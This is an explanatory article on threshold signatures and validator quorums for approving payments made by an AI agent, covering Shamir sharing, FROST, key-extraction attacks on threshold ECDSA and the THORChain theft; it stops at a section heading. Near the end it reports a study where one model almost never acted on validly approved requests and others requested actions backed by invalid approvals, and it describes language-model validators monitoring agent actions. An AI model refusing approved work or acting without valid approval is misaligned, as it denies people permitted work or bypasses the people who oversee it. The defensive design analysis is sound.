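Since 160 is 9 × 17 + 7, the answer is 7. The other pairs also give 7, with different weights. For A and B, the weights are 2 and 16, which gives 2 × 12 + 16 × 0 = 24, which is 17 + 7.

A single share gives no information about the secret. Validator A's share shows that the line passes through 12 at x = 1, but each of the 17 possible secrets fits that point with exactly one slope. If the secret were 3, for instance, the slope would be 9. Every slope was equally likely, so the share doesn't favor any of these secrets. A real key is split the same way, with a prime number of about 77 digits in place of 17.

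The company can require three shares by using a parabola instead of a line, because three points determine a parabola. In general, a t-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if a fire destroyed two shares and a thief copied two of the remaining three, the company could still recover the secret but the thief could not.

Shamir's method is good for backups but has a weakness when used for signing, because some machine has to collect two shares and reconstruct the key to sign an approval. An attacker who controls that machine can copy the key and sign later approvals without the shares.

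### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid this because each validator uses its share where it is. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, define a threshold scheme as a distributed computation that does the work of a cryptographic algorithm without ever combining the key in one place. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets many of the cryptographic standards used around the world.)

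This is easiest with Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. A single signer with key d picks a secret random number k and publishes a value derived from it. The signer then hashes that value, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge. The secret part of the calculation is

s = k + c·d

The formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers, so several parties can each calculate a piece of the result. Suppose A and C want to sign with the shares above, and the challenge is 2. A picks the random number 9 and C picks 4.

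- A computes 9 + 2 × 10 × 12 = 249, which is 11 modulo 17.
- C computes 4 + 2 × 8 × 5 = 84, which is 16 modulo 17.
- The two pieces add up to 27, which is 10 modulo 17.

A single signer with the whole key and the combined random number of 13 would have computed 13 + 2 × 7 = 27, which is also 10 modulo 17. The threshold scheme produces the same signature without any machine ever holding the key 7. A's random number also hides A's share, so nobody can work out the share from A's piece of the signature.

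FROST is a practical version of this idea. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify it in two rounds, with a coordinator that carries messages between the signers. For the payments validators it would work like this:

1. The coordinator asks A and C to take part. Each picks two secret random numbers and sends the coordinator public values derived from them.
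2. The coordinator sends both validators the approval to be signed, along with all the public values.
3. Each validator checks the proposed payment, computes its piece of the signature and deletes its random numbers.
4. The coordinator adds the pieces, checks the finished signature and sends it to the executor.

Each validator needs two random numbers because FROST multiplies one of them by a hash of the message and every signer's public values. This ties each validator's piece of the signature to one approval and one group of signers, which blocks forgery attacks that worked on earlier Schnorr threshold schemes.

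The coordinator holds no secrets. According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and t − 1 signers cannot forge a signature, provided the shares were created securely. But the attacker can prevent signatures, because every signer chosen for a round has to complete it honestly. FROST can produce signatures that pass an ordinary Ed25519 check, so an executor that already accepts Ed25519 needs no new software.

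BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, are simpler to divide. The signer hashes the message to a point on an elliptic curve and multiplies that point by the key, without using a random number. Each validator multiplies the same point by its own share of the key, and anyone can combine the results using the weights from Shamir's method, so the validators need only one round and don't have to coordinate in advance. However, the executor needs software that can check BLS signatures. NIST lists a threshold BLS proposal among schemes whose underlying signature it has not standardised.

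ECDSA is harder to divide among validators. Its formula multiplies the inverse of the random number by an expression that contains the key, so the validators have to multiply two secrets that none of them knows. Protocols for this exist, but they are more complex, and flaws in some implementations have exposed keys. A company that can choose the signature scheme for its approvals would do better with Ed25519.

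### Creating the key without a dealer

If one computer, called the dealer, generates the key and hands out the shares, it holds the whole key while doing so. An attacker who controls the dealer at that time, or later finds a copy of the key that wasn't deleted, doesn't need any shares. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every validator contribute part of the key.

In the example, each validator draws its own random line. A chooses 2 + x, B chooses 4 + 3x, and C chooses 1 + x. Each sends the other two the values of its line at their positions, and every validator adds up what it has:

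| Line | Value for A (x = 1) | Value for B (x = 2) | Value for C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's line, 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B's line, 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| C's line, 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, so the validators end up with the same shares as before. The key is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but each validator holds only its own part of that sum.

A dishonest validator could send the others values that don't lie on one line, which would make their shares useless. To prevent this, each validator also publishes commitments to its line, which let every recipient check the number it received without learning the line's slope or starting point. Real protocols need further safeguards, for instance against a validator that waits to see the others' commitments before choosing its own line.

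The FROST specification leaves key generation out of scope and describes the dealer method in an appendix. A company that adopts FROST therefore has to choose a key generation protocol separately, and a careless choice would bring back the single point of failure.

### How far standardisation has come

The FROST document is an informational publication, not a standard. NIST's work is at an earlier stage. NIST still lists its August 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft. It finalized its call for threshold schemes in January 2026 and then received 60 proposals over three rounds of previews, including FROST, several for ECDSA, and TORTL for distributed key generation. Full submissions come next, and analysis of them will inform later recommendations.

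Brandão and Peralta warn submitters that NIST plans to disallow its current signature schemes that are vulnerable to quantum computers, such as Ed25519 and ECDSA, by 2035. Three of the previews propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, one of NIST's replacements, and two of those three report patents or pending patents that may apply.

The company doesn't need to wait for better schemes, because an approval that expires in a few minutes doesn't have to resist a computer built ten years later, and the executor can be given a new key when those schemes are ready. Somebody with a quantum computer could eventually forge records that look just like the old approvals kept for auditors, but the company can protect those approvals with a dated hash of the log.

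### Every share holder has to judge the action

This mathematics protects the key but not the decision to use it. Suppose the company keeps one central validator and adds five signing servers with a 3-of-5 threshold. The validator checks each payment, and the servers sign whatever it approves. A thief now needs shares from three servers to steal the key. But an attacker who changes the validator's limit to $10,000,000 can get payments up to that amount signed without stealing the key.

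A threshold scheme protects the decision only if each share holder judges the action itself before signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check the content of messages so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". They suggest that each signer in a digital currency system might check that a transaction is well formed and that the relevant people allow and intend it.

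Each validator therefore needs every field of the proposal, including the amount and the account, and should convert them to canonical form and compute the hash itself. A validator that receives only a hash from the coordinator can't distinguish a $2,400 invoice from a $900,000 transfer. Each validator also needs its own copy of the policy and its own source for facts such as the account balance. If three validators read the day's total from the same file, an attacker who changes that file can get all three to approve the payment.

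*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, proposes something similar for the agent itself. Several servers each run a copy of the agent, agree on a transaction, and then sign it jointly with their key shares. Because each server both takes part in the decision and holds a share, a server that disagrees can withhold its share. This requires running the agent several times. The user's device is the dealer, which splits the key and sends out the shares.

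Separate judgments create a new problem with running totals. Suppose each of the three validators enforces the $10,000 daily limit but counts only the payments it has signed. The agent proposes three payments of $5,000:

| Payment | Signed by | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $5,000 | A and B | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Second $5,000 | B and C | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
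| Third $5,000 | A and C | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

No validator has exceeded its limit, but $15,000 has left the account. This can happen without a compromised validator if the coordinator picks a different pair each time, which it might do just to spread the work. Each validator should therefore count every approved payment, including those it did not sign. The executor would also catch the third payment from its own running total.

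### The approval rule and the signing threshold

A company may require two officers to approve any invoice above $5,000. That rule is separate from the number of machines needed to produce a signature. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a payments company, makes this distinction. The officers might hold no key shares, while the machines that sign might have no authority to approve payments. A payment should go out only if the officers have satisfied the approval rule and the machines have met the signing threshold.

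In the payments example, the finance director and the head of the department could each sign the invoice with their own keys. Validators A, B and C would check both signatures and the daily limit as part of the policy, and any two validators could then issue the approval. The company would need to change only the policy when the finance director leaves, and only the key shares when it replaces a validator.

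Using the key-sharing threshold as the approval rule can let the wrong people approve an action. Suppose the company gives key shares to five managers and lets any two of them sign. Two managers from one department could then approve their own department's invoices, even if company policy requires somebody from finance. The executor couldn't detect this, because a threshold signature looks like a single signer's and doesn't show which two managers took part. Counted signatures are better for approval rules because they identify the signers.

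Tacl and colleagues' design still relies on a single service to authorize payments. Once the approvals and compliance checks are complete, this service issues a one-time credential for the exact transaction. The signing machines check the credential, recompute the transaction's hash and refuse to sign if anything has changed, which prevents tampering between approval and signature. But they do not repeat the approval and compliance checks, so an attacker who controls the service can get any payment signed, however many shares the key is split into. The company could fix this by requiring credentials from several independent services, or by having the signing machines check the officers' signatures and the limits themselves.

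A company that writes its own executor should usually start with counted signatures. They need no special cryptography or key generation ceremony, and they show who approved each payment. A threshold signature is worth the extra work if the executor accepts only one key, or if so many rely on the validators that updating every executor's key list would be difficult.

### The odds if validators fail independently

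Suppose each validator has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year and these events are independent. The 5% is only an illustration. An attacker can defeat a 2-of-3 scheme by compromising exactly two validators, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That is about 0.73%, roughly a seventh of the risk with one validator. For t-of-n, with a chance p for each validator, the general formula is

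P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i validators from n. The same formula gives the availability of the scheme if p is the chance that a validator is working. The table assumes 99% for each:

| Scheme | Chance that an attacker can approve payments | Share of time the scheme is available |
|---|---|---|
| One validator | 5% | 99% |
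| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 98.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 99.97% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 97.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.999% |

Requiring all three validators to approve gives the best protection against false approvals, but payments would stop for about 260 hours a year, compared with fewer than three hours for 2-of-3. It also makes sabotage easier, because an attacker can block a 3-of-3 scheme by compromising any one validator, which has a 14% chance, whereas blocking a 2-of-3 scheme takes two. For most companies 2-of-3 is a reasonable start. A 3-of-5 scheme protects better against both false approvals and blocked payments, if the company can run five independent validators.

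The benefit depends on that separation. If A, B and C run the same program on the same host, one flaw or one administrator can defeat all three, and the chance of a false approval stays close to 5%.

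## How do threshold schemes fail in operation?

With a 2-of-3 threshold, an attacker should need to compromise two validators to get a bad payment approved. Sometimes one is enough, because the policy depends on earlier approvals that the honest validators have no record of, or because a flaw in the signing software leaks the key. A threshold scheme can also stop approving anything at all.

### Two approvals and no complete total

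Suppose an attacker controls validator B, while A and C still follow their programs. The daily limit is $10,000. The agent proposes a $6,000 payment, and A and B sign it. The agent then sends another $6,000 payment to B and C. C has no record of the first payment and B doesn't report it, so C signs too. The account has lost $12,000, although A and C have each counted only $6,000.

A and C could send each other a message about every payment they sign, but this fails if the message arrives late. The attacker can cause this by submitting both payments at the same moment, or by delaying the message if they control the network.

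To catch the second payment reliably, the company needs at least one honest validator to take part in both approvals. Two groups of t validators fill 2t places, and there are only n validators to fill them, so at least 2t − n validators belong to both groups. If f validators are corrupt, all of them could be in that overlap. An honest validator is certain to be there only if

2t − n > f

With 2-of-3, any two approving groups share at least 4 − 3 = 1 validator, which is not enough to guarantee that they share an honest one. In the example, the shared validator is B. With 3-of-4, they share at least 6 − 4 = 2, so at least one shared validator is honest. If A, B and C approve the first $6,000, any other group of three must include A or C, which will refuse the second.

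| Scheme | Smallest overlap | Corrupt validators tolerated | Validators needed to block all payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A 3-of-5 scheme is harder to rob outright than a 2-of-3 scheme, but one corrupt validator can still split its running total. If the company also wants payments to continue when the f corrupt validators refuse to sign, t can be at most n − f. Combining this limit with the condition for preventing a split gives n > 3f, so the company needs at least four validators to withstand one corrupt member and seven to withstand two.

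### Why the validators need a common order

Because the signing groups overlap, an honest validator can catch any two payments that conflict, but each validator may see only part of a daily total that builds up over many payments. Suppose the company runs a 3-of-4 scheme and B is corrupt. The agent makes three payments of $5,000. B signs all three, the first with A and C, the second with C and D, and the third with A and D. Each honest validator has counted $10,000, but $15,000 has left the account.

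The validators can fix this by agreeing on one order of payments and numbering each payment. An honest validator signs only one payment for each number, and it signs payment 3 only after it has received the approvals for payments 1 and 2. Two different payments can't both be approved as number 3, because any two groups large enough to approve a payment share at least one honest validator, which would have had to sign both. Every honest signer therefore has the full total of earlier approved payments when it signs.

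Letting each validator sign only one action per number can cause a deadlock. If A and B sign one payment as number 3 while C and D sign another, neither payment has the three signatures it needs, and no validator may sign again for that number. Agreement protocols avoid this by having a leader propose the order, with rules for replacing a leader that fails, but the extra messages add delay. If a protocol takes three steps and each message takes 50 milliseconds, agreement adds 150 milliseconds to each action. That is trivial for an invoice, but it adds 25 minutes to 10,000 file changes made one after another, unless the validators approve them in batches.

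The company can limit the overhead by enforcing an order only among actions that affect each other. Rhodes and Kang, for example, require an order between two changes only if they affect the same resource. Payments from accounts with separate limits could then go ahead in parallel. If all payments go through one executor, a running total kept by that executor adds even less overhead and would catch the overspending even with three validators.

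### When one party can take the whole key

All of this assumes that nobody can sign with fewer than t shares, but researchers have repeatedly found threshold ECDSA software in which a single corrupt party could obtain the whole key.

Many of the flaws involve Paillier encryption, which lets one party calculate with another's number without decrypting it. ECDSA protocols use it to multiply secrets. Each party publishes an encryption key that should be the product of two large primes. If a dishonest party builds its key from many small primes, the answers it receives can reveal the remainders when another party's secret is divided by those primes. Enough remainders identify the secret. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7.

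BitForge, a set of flaws disclosed in 2023, includes this one. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, describe the attacks on GG18 and GG20, two widely used protocols, and on two others. Each attack needs one corrupt party:

| Protocol | Signatures needed | What was missing | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindell17, as implemented | 256 | A safe response to invalid signatures | A proof that each encrypted piece is well formed |
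| GG18 and GG20, newer settings | 16 | A proof that the encryption key has two large primes | Add the proof |
| GG18 and GG20, older settings | About a million per other party | The same proof | Add the proof |
| BitGo's own protocol | 1 | All the proofs of honest behavior | Withdraw the protocol |

Researchers at Fireblocks tested two of the attacks on their own accounts at the wallet companies ZenGo and BitGo, and recovered the complete key each time. Fireblocks competes with these companies, but the recovered keys are hard to dispute.

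TSSHOCK, another group of attacks from 2023, let a dishonest party forge one of the proofs meant to keep it honest. *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues) traces one of the flaws to libraries that joined a list of numbers into one string before hashing it. Different lists could produce the same string, so the dishonest party could change its numbers after learning the hash. Including the length of each number in the string fixes this. Verichains, the security company behind the work, extracted a full key after one or two signatures.

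Changing protocols doesn't guarantee safety. Trail of Bits' *Don’t overextend your Oblivious Transfer* (2023) reports a key-recovery attack on threshold ECDSA that uses a different technique for multiplying secrets. CGGMP21, a successor to GG20, proved vulnerable in 2025. Varlakov's *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* says the original paper's security proof assumed a check that its instructions left out. His company's library followed those instructions, so it omitted the check too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66016* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 because one malicious signer could reconstruct the key.

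Varlakov also describes an attack that doesn't need the key. To save time, some signers do most of the signing computation before they receive the message. If they then sign a bare hash, an attacker can choose the hash so that they can convert the signature into a valid one for another message. The validators can prevent this by computing the hash themselves from the full proposal, which they should have anyway to judge the payment.

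### The THORChain theft

THORChain is a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies. Anyone who puts up enough money can become one of its validators, who hold the network's funds in shared vaults. According to THORChain, an 18-member group needed 12 signers. In May 2026, however, a single new member stole about $10 million.

According to THORChain's post-mortem, the attacker joined with a malformed Paillier key and then made signing fail 864 times in two and a half days. Each failure looked like an ordinary fault but leaked part of the other validators' key shares. The attacker eventually reconstructed the vault's full ECDSA key and took the vault's funds before the automatic safeguards could respond.

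The attack on THORChain combined three flaws in an old copy of a signing library. The library's maintainers had fixed two of them in 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain's security team had judged each one too minor for an urgent upgrade. This was an understandable mistake, since nobody had published an attack that combined them. A company that uses threshold signatures should install every security fix to its signing library, even when the flaw looks harmless.

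It should also count signing failures for each validator. THORChain did not do this, and says one validator's unusually large share of the failures would have been a valuable early warning. It now plans to monitor these failures.

### A key that nobody can use

The theft did not affect funds on chains such as Solana, which use EdDSA signatures, the family that includes Ed25519. This supports choosing Ed25519 for approvals, but key generation can still be vulnerable. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) lists ten implementations, including FROST's reference version, in which one participant could secretly raise the threshold.

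In the earlier example, the validators' three lines added up to 7 + 5x, so any two validators could use the key 7. Suppose C replaces its line, 1 + x, with a parabola, 1 + x + 3x². The sum is now a parabola as well, and the shares modulo 17 become 15, 12 and 15. A and C combine theirs as before:

10 × 15 + 8 × 15 = 270

That reduces to 15 instead of 7, so their signature is invalid. The other pairs also get wrong answers. If C had used a cubic curve, even all three validators together couldn't have recovered the key.

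Each validator publishes one commitment for each term of its formula, so to prevent this failure the others only need to count the commitments and reject any set that doesn't have exactly two. The company should also have every pair of validators sign a test message before the executor accepts the new public key. A payments company would suffer only an outage from this failure because it could replace its approval key, but a cryptocurrency wallet could lose its money if the failure happened while it was redistributing an existing key.

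### Refreshing the shares

An attacker can steal two shares at different times. They could copy A's share in March, lose access when the company rebuilds the machine, and copy C's in September. If the shares haven't changed in between, the attacker has the key.

A share refresh changes the shares but keeps the key. Each validator draws a random line that has the value 0 at x = 0 and sends the others their points on it. If A draws x, B draws 2x and C draws x, the total is 4x. The validators add their points to their old shares:

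| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Added value | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| New share, modulo 17 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

A and C can still recover the key, 7, from their new shares, because 10 × 16 + 8 × 0 = 160, which is 7 modulo 17. The thief, who has A's old share and C's new one, gets the wrong key, because 10 × 12 + 8 × 0 = 120, which is 1 modulo 17.

Refreshing shares works only if the validators delete their old shares, including any in backups. The company should also rebuild the machines at each refresh, or an intruder who is still there can copy the new share. Under the earlier assumption that each validator has an independent 5% chance of compromise a year, an attacker has a 0.73% chance of collecting two of the three shares within a year. If monthly rebuilding and refreshing force the attacker to take both shares in the same month, the chance falls to about 0.07%.

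Some networks regularly replace the whole key. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) reports that tBTC, which holds bitcoin under a 51-of-100 threshold, changes wallets every two weeks. THORChain aimed to replace its vault keys every three days, but its attacker needed only two and a half days. Frequent replacement doesn't help if a flaw leaks the whole key before the next replacement.

### Changing the members

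An attacker who can change the membership doesn't need to steal shares. If they add two validators they control, D and E, the rule becomes 2-of-5 and those two can approve any payment. Lowering the threshold to one would let B approve payments alone.

Replacing a lost share is almost as dangerous. Two points determine the line, so B and C can together compute A's share. An attacker who convinces them that A's disk has failed could receive a copy of that share while the real A is still running.

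Flaws in the software make this worse. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) describes libraries in which a participant could steal other members' keys by choosing a malicious ID when joining or when the group redistributed its shares. The ID is the participant's position on the line, and the secret is at position 0. Modulo 17, position 17 is the same as position 0, so the software must reduce every ID before checking that none is zero and no two are equal.

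With a threshold signature, the public key can stay the same after a membership change, so the executor cannot detect that the threshold has fallen. Raising the threshold is also unreliable, because two old shares can still reconstruct the key if anyone kept them. The company should therefore create a new key whenever it removes a member or raises the threshold. With counted signatures, the executor stores the member list and the threshold, so a change takes effect as soon as somebody edits them.

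None of these changes should go through the process for ordinary payments. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) treats the approval threshold for a robot's actions as a privileged setting that only authenticated operators or supervisors may change. Text that the robot's model reads or writes can't alter it. The payments company could require approval from two named officers as well as the existing validators, and a day's notice. It shouldn't require every validator to agree, because the change may be meant to replace one that has failed.

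THORChain is considering a rule that new validators start with smaller vaults. A company could similarly count a new validator's approval only towards small payments during its first month.

### Refusal and failed signatures

In a t-of-n scheme, any n − t + 1 validators can block every payment, and fewer can delay payments. If two validators in a 3-of-5 scheme are saboteurs, only one of the ten possible groups of three excludes both. A coordinator that picked groups at random would need ten attempts on average to find it. It should instead check each validator's piece of the signature and leave out whoever sent a bad one.

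The response to a failed signature can create a weakness. Lindell17 requires the parties to stop signing after an invalid signature, but Makriyannis and colleagues note that an attacker could then lock a wallet indefinitely by changing a single bit. THORChain retried failed signatures, and each retry leaked more of the key. A sensible compromise is to suspend a validator after a few unexplained failures and let the others continue. Someone still has to investigate, since software can attribute a failure to an honest participant when another caused it, as Trail of Bits warns.

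Payments can also stop without an attacker. Suppose the company lowers the limit at noon, but only A has received the new policy and B is offline. A and C then sign approvals with different policy versions, and the executor can't count them together.

### Waiting for people

Computers can usually produce a threshold signature in well under a second, but the people who approve it may take hours. Suppose each of three officers has a 70% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that at least two answer in time is 78%, compared with 49% if two particular officers must both answer. All three may be away at night or during a holiday, so assuming independence probably overstates the 78% figure.

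The officers should sign the invoice before the validators begin. Their signatures can stay valid for days, while the validators check the current balance and issue an approval that expires in minutes. If the approval had to wait for the officers, it would need a long expiry time and could be based on an outdated balance.

Starting a threshold signature early also leaves secret one-time numbers in storage, and a validator restored from a backup might use the same number twice. In the simplified Schnorr example, A's piece with a challenge of 2 was 9 + 2 × 10 × 12, or 11 modulo 17. If A reused the 9 with a challenge of 5, its piece would be 14. The pieces differ by 3, and so do the challenges, so an attacker could solve 3 = 3 × 10 × A's share (modulo 17) and find the share, 12. FROST uses two random numbers, so an attacker would need three such pieces instead of two. Validators should delete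 all unused one-time numbers before a backup and again after a restore.

### When a language model ignores a valid approval

An action may not happen even after all the required signers approve it if a language model decides whether to use their approval. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated tasks such as paying an expense claim. The model was told that the expense had been approved but couldn't verify this. The tests of signing rules included a single signer, two required signers and any two of three.

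Under the 2-of-3 rule, Claude Sonnet 5 had a "true-state utilization" of 0.8%. This means that when the claim was true, it took the protected action in fewer than one case in a hundred. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether this counts requests or completed actions. The figure does not measure how long signers took or how often two of them were available. (GPT-5.4 also has a figure of 0.8% in the paper, but that is how often it requested an action with an invalid proof.)

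The result probably reflects Claude's caution more than a drawback of 2-of-3 signing. When two compromised signers supported a false claim, Claude requested the action in 3.3% of cases under the 2-of-3 rule and 33.3% when the rule required two particular signers. Both rules need two signatures, so the number of signatures can't explain the difference. In a separate test, Llama 4 Maverick completed every justified action under 2-of-3. However, it was the only model in that test because Claude and Nemotron had failed the pilot's behavioral checks, and those checks could exclude models for being cautious.

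Other models often requested the protected action even when the proofs were invalid. Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1% of these cases and Llama in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because an ordinary program checked the proofs. The payments executor should also be an ordinary program, so that a model can't block a validly approved payment or make one without approval.

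## Do several validators fail independently?

Validators usually don't fail completely independently, and even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of adding more. The earlier figures of 0.73% for a 2-of-3 scheme and 0.12% for 3-of-5 assumed that each validator had a separate 5% chance of compromise a year. Suppose instead that 1 of those 5 percentage points comes from an event that compromises all the validators at once, such as the theft of a password for the cloud account that runs them.

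Let c be the chance of the shared event, and q each validator's chance of being compromised separately if that event doesn't happen. Each validator's total risk is still 5%, so

c + (1 − c)·q = 0.05

With c at 1%, q is 4.04%. An attacker can approve payments if the shared event happens, or if it doesn't and at least t validators are compromised separately:

P = c + (1 − c) · Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to n

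For 2-of-3 this gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00477, or about 1.5%. For 3-of-5 it gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00062, or about 1.1%.

| Part of the 5% that is shared | 2-of-3 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 points | 0.80% | 0.21% |
| 1 point | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 2.5 points | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All 5 points | 5% | 5% |

If the validators are independent, going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes a successful attack about six times less likely. If they share one point of failure, the same change reduces the risk by only about a quarter, and adding more validators can never bring it below 1%. Halving the shared risk would also bring the 2-of-3 scheme's risk to about 1.1%, without adding validators.

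### What validators can share

| Shared cause | How one event defeats several validators | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An unusual proposal triggers the same bug in each copy | Programs by different teams, using different libraries |
| Cloud account | An intruder with the account's password replaces them | Accounts with different providers |
| Administrator | One employee changes every policy | A different administrator for each validator |
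| Hardware maker | One flaw in a TEE exposes their signing keys | Processors from different makers |
| Model family | The models misjudge the same payment | Models from different families and of different sizes |
| Prompt | The instructions overlook the same danger | Prompts written by different people |
| Data source | A false balance makes a bad payment look acceptable | A separate source for each validator |

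A shared cause can defeat the scheme without affecting every validator. If A and B run on Intel processors and C runs on AMD, a flaw in Intel's TEE could defeat a 2-of-3 scheme. The company should therefore make sure that no single cause can compromise t validators. For a 3-of-5 scheme, it could use three hardware makers and split the validators two, two and one.

A company can easily separate the validators in one respect and leave them connected in another. It might run them on three clouds but update all three with the same deployment tool, so anyone who controls the tool controls the validators. Running a different program for each validator also adds work, because each program needs its own security fixes. If the company doesn't have the staff for that, each validator may become easier to compromise.

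### Programs written by different people

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested engineers' long-held hope that programs written separately would fail on different inputs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

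Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so that independent failures would have produced. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer knew that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Three teams writing a payments validator could all forget to convert foreign currencies before adding up the day's payments.

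Writing the programs separately still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's tables imply that if someone picked three of the 27 programs at random, at least two would fail together on about 37 cases in a million. A single program failed on about 702 in a million on average, so requiring two of three to agree would have made failures roughly 19 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 1 case in a million.

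Knight and Leveson tested one application, and they say their result means that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A company can test its validators together and count how often they make the same mistake. If two validators never make the same mistake in 3,000 random tests, the company can be 95% confident only that they do so in fewer than about one case in 1,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

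### Semantic Quorum Assurance

Validators that use language models can share mistakes of judgment as well as bugs. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that tries to limit this by choosing models that tend to make different mistakes. In the paper, an agent manages cloud servers and submits each proposed change, such as deleting old backups, with a signed record of what it read and did beforehand.

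1. The control program scores how much harm the change could do. The score depends on how many resources it affects, what privileges it needs, whether anyone can undo it and how sensitive the data is. Missing evidence raises the score.
2. The program selects two, four or seven validators, with more for riskier changes. Each combines a model with a role, such as security auditor or database administrator.
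3. Each validator examines the change in isolation and signs its vote. The signature also covers hashes of the change and the evidence, and a sequence number.
4. The program multiplies each approval by the validator's weight and by a confidence score based on its past reliability. The total has to reach a threshold that rises with the risk.
5. The executor repeats the selection of validators, checks the signatures and the total, and then makes the change.

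A validator in a critical role also has a veto. If the backup specialist rejects a deletion with enough confidence, approvals from all the others can't override it. This protects against a mistake that most of the validators share, but it also lets an attacker who compromises one such validator block changes.

In step 2, the program rejects any pair of validators whose failures are too closely correlated. For validators 1 and 2, the correlation is

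ρ = Cov(F₁, F₂) / √(Var(F₁) · Var(F₂))

F is 1 when a validator misjudges a change and 0 when it judges correctly. The correlation between validators' F values is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

The same formula works for compromises. In the payments example with one shared point, the probability that two particular validators are both compromised is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404², or 1.16%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by 0.05 × 0.95 gives a correlation of about 0.19. Even this low correlation doubled the risk for 2-of-3 and raised it about ninefold for 3-of-5.

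He and Yu tested their system on 500 scenarios, of which 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to set the weights and estimate the correlations. The results come from 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios among the rest, with five runs of each:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Single-agent validation | 18.5% | 8.7% |
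| Quorum with one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators, 2.36 with four and 4.12 with seven. A check cost about half a cent for low-risk changes and 8 cents for high-risk ones.

He and Yu didn't report results for one strong, separate validator, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 18.5% to 0.3% came from the quorum. In the 18.5% baseline, the agent's own model reviewed its proposal, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of replacing one independent validator with several. The one-model quorum is also hard to compare with the full system, because all its members used the small, fast model, while the full system also included two leading models. Still, the one-model quorum's result suggests that asking the same model several times achieves little.

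He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time. Unsafe approvals rose to 3.7% without vetoes and to 14.8% when the validators had generic roles, so specialised instructions may matter about as much as different models. They call these results preliminary.

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 runs, which cover only 120 different unsafe scenarios. He and Yu generated the scenarios from their own templates and checked the labels themselves, so the test cases resemble the calibration cases. They also excluded ambiguous scenarios from these results, where the agent hasn't supplied enough information and a careful validator should refuse or ask for more. Such cases are common in real operations, and approving one could be just as harmful.

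The validators also share a control program, which supplies their view of the servers and relays all their requests to the models. An attacker who controls this program could give seven different models the same false picture of the servers. He and Yu assume that the program and its host are trustworthy, so their design leaves the data source and the administrator as common causes of failure.

### How often language models make the same mistake

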